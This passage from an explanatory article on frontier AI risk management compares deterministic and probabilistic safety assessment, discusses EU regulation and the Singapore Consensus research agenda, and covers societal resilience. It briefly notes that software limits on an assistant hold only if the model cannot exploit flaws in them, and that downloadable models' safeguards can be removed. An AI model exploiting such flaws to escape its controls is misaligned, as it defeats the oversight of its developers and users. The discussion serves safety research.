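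A probabilistic assessment estimates how likely an accident is. A deterministic one tests whether the system would stay safe if a specified thing went wrong, however unlikely that is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer can check it by assuming that each component fails in turn and working out the consequences. This doesn't require data on how often components fail, which is an advantage for rare disasters. But the check covers only the failures that somebody has listed, and two failures at once may still be fatal.

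Developers can offer little evidence of this kind about a language model. Engineers choose a reactor's parts and know what each does, but a model's behaviour emerges from training on enormous amounts of data. The researchers who make this comparison therefore call for AI whose safety developers can prove, at least for the most severe risks.

Until such systems exist, companies can get some guarantees from the software around the model. The office assistant can't forward a confidential file if it has no tool for sending mail, whatever an attacker writes. But that holds only if the surrounding software has no flaw that the model could exploit, and AI has become good at finding such flaws. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. For the most capable models, even these guarantees may have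 to be stated as probabilities.

The same researchers outline how regulators might use both kinds of evidence. Developers would have to model scenarios and the dependence between events, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a preset risk tolerance before certifying a system for release. The EU has adopted part of this. Developers who follow the Code both model and estimate their risks, but they also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they must justify to the AI Office. Risk models can't determine how much risk society should tolerate, which is a political question.

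### What researchers want to measure next

The Singapore Consensus includes methods such as those used in nuclear safety and aircraft control in its research agenda, and notes that developers don't yet use them widely for AI. It also calls for uplift studies, which are experiments that compare results with and without AI. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores as a cheaper substitute for these studies.

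The 2026 edition adds a fourth area of research, societal resilience, because efforts to prevent harm have not been enough. It includes faster repair of software flaws, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reporting of incidents. In the layered model, these responses make people and institutions less vulnerable, and they work even when a model's developer has no safeguards. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

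Its contributors consider research on AI's effects on society greatly under-emphasised, partly because those effects are diffuse. One team analysed posts on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users and found a sharp rise in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. The posts provided evidence about exposure and vulnerability that the researchers could collect without access to the model.
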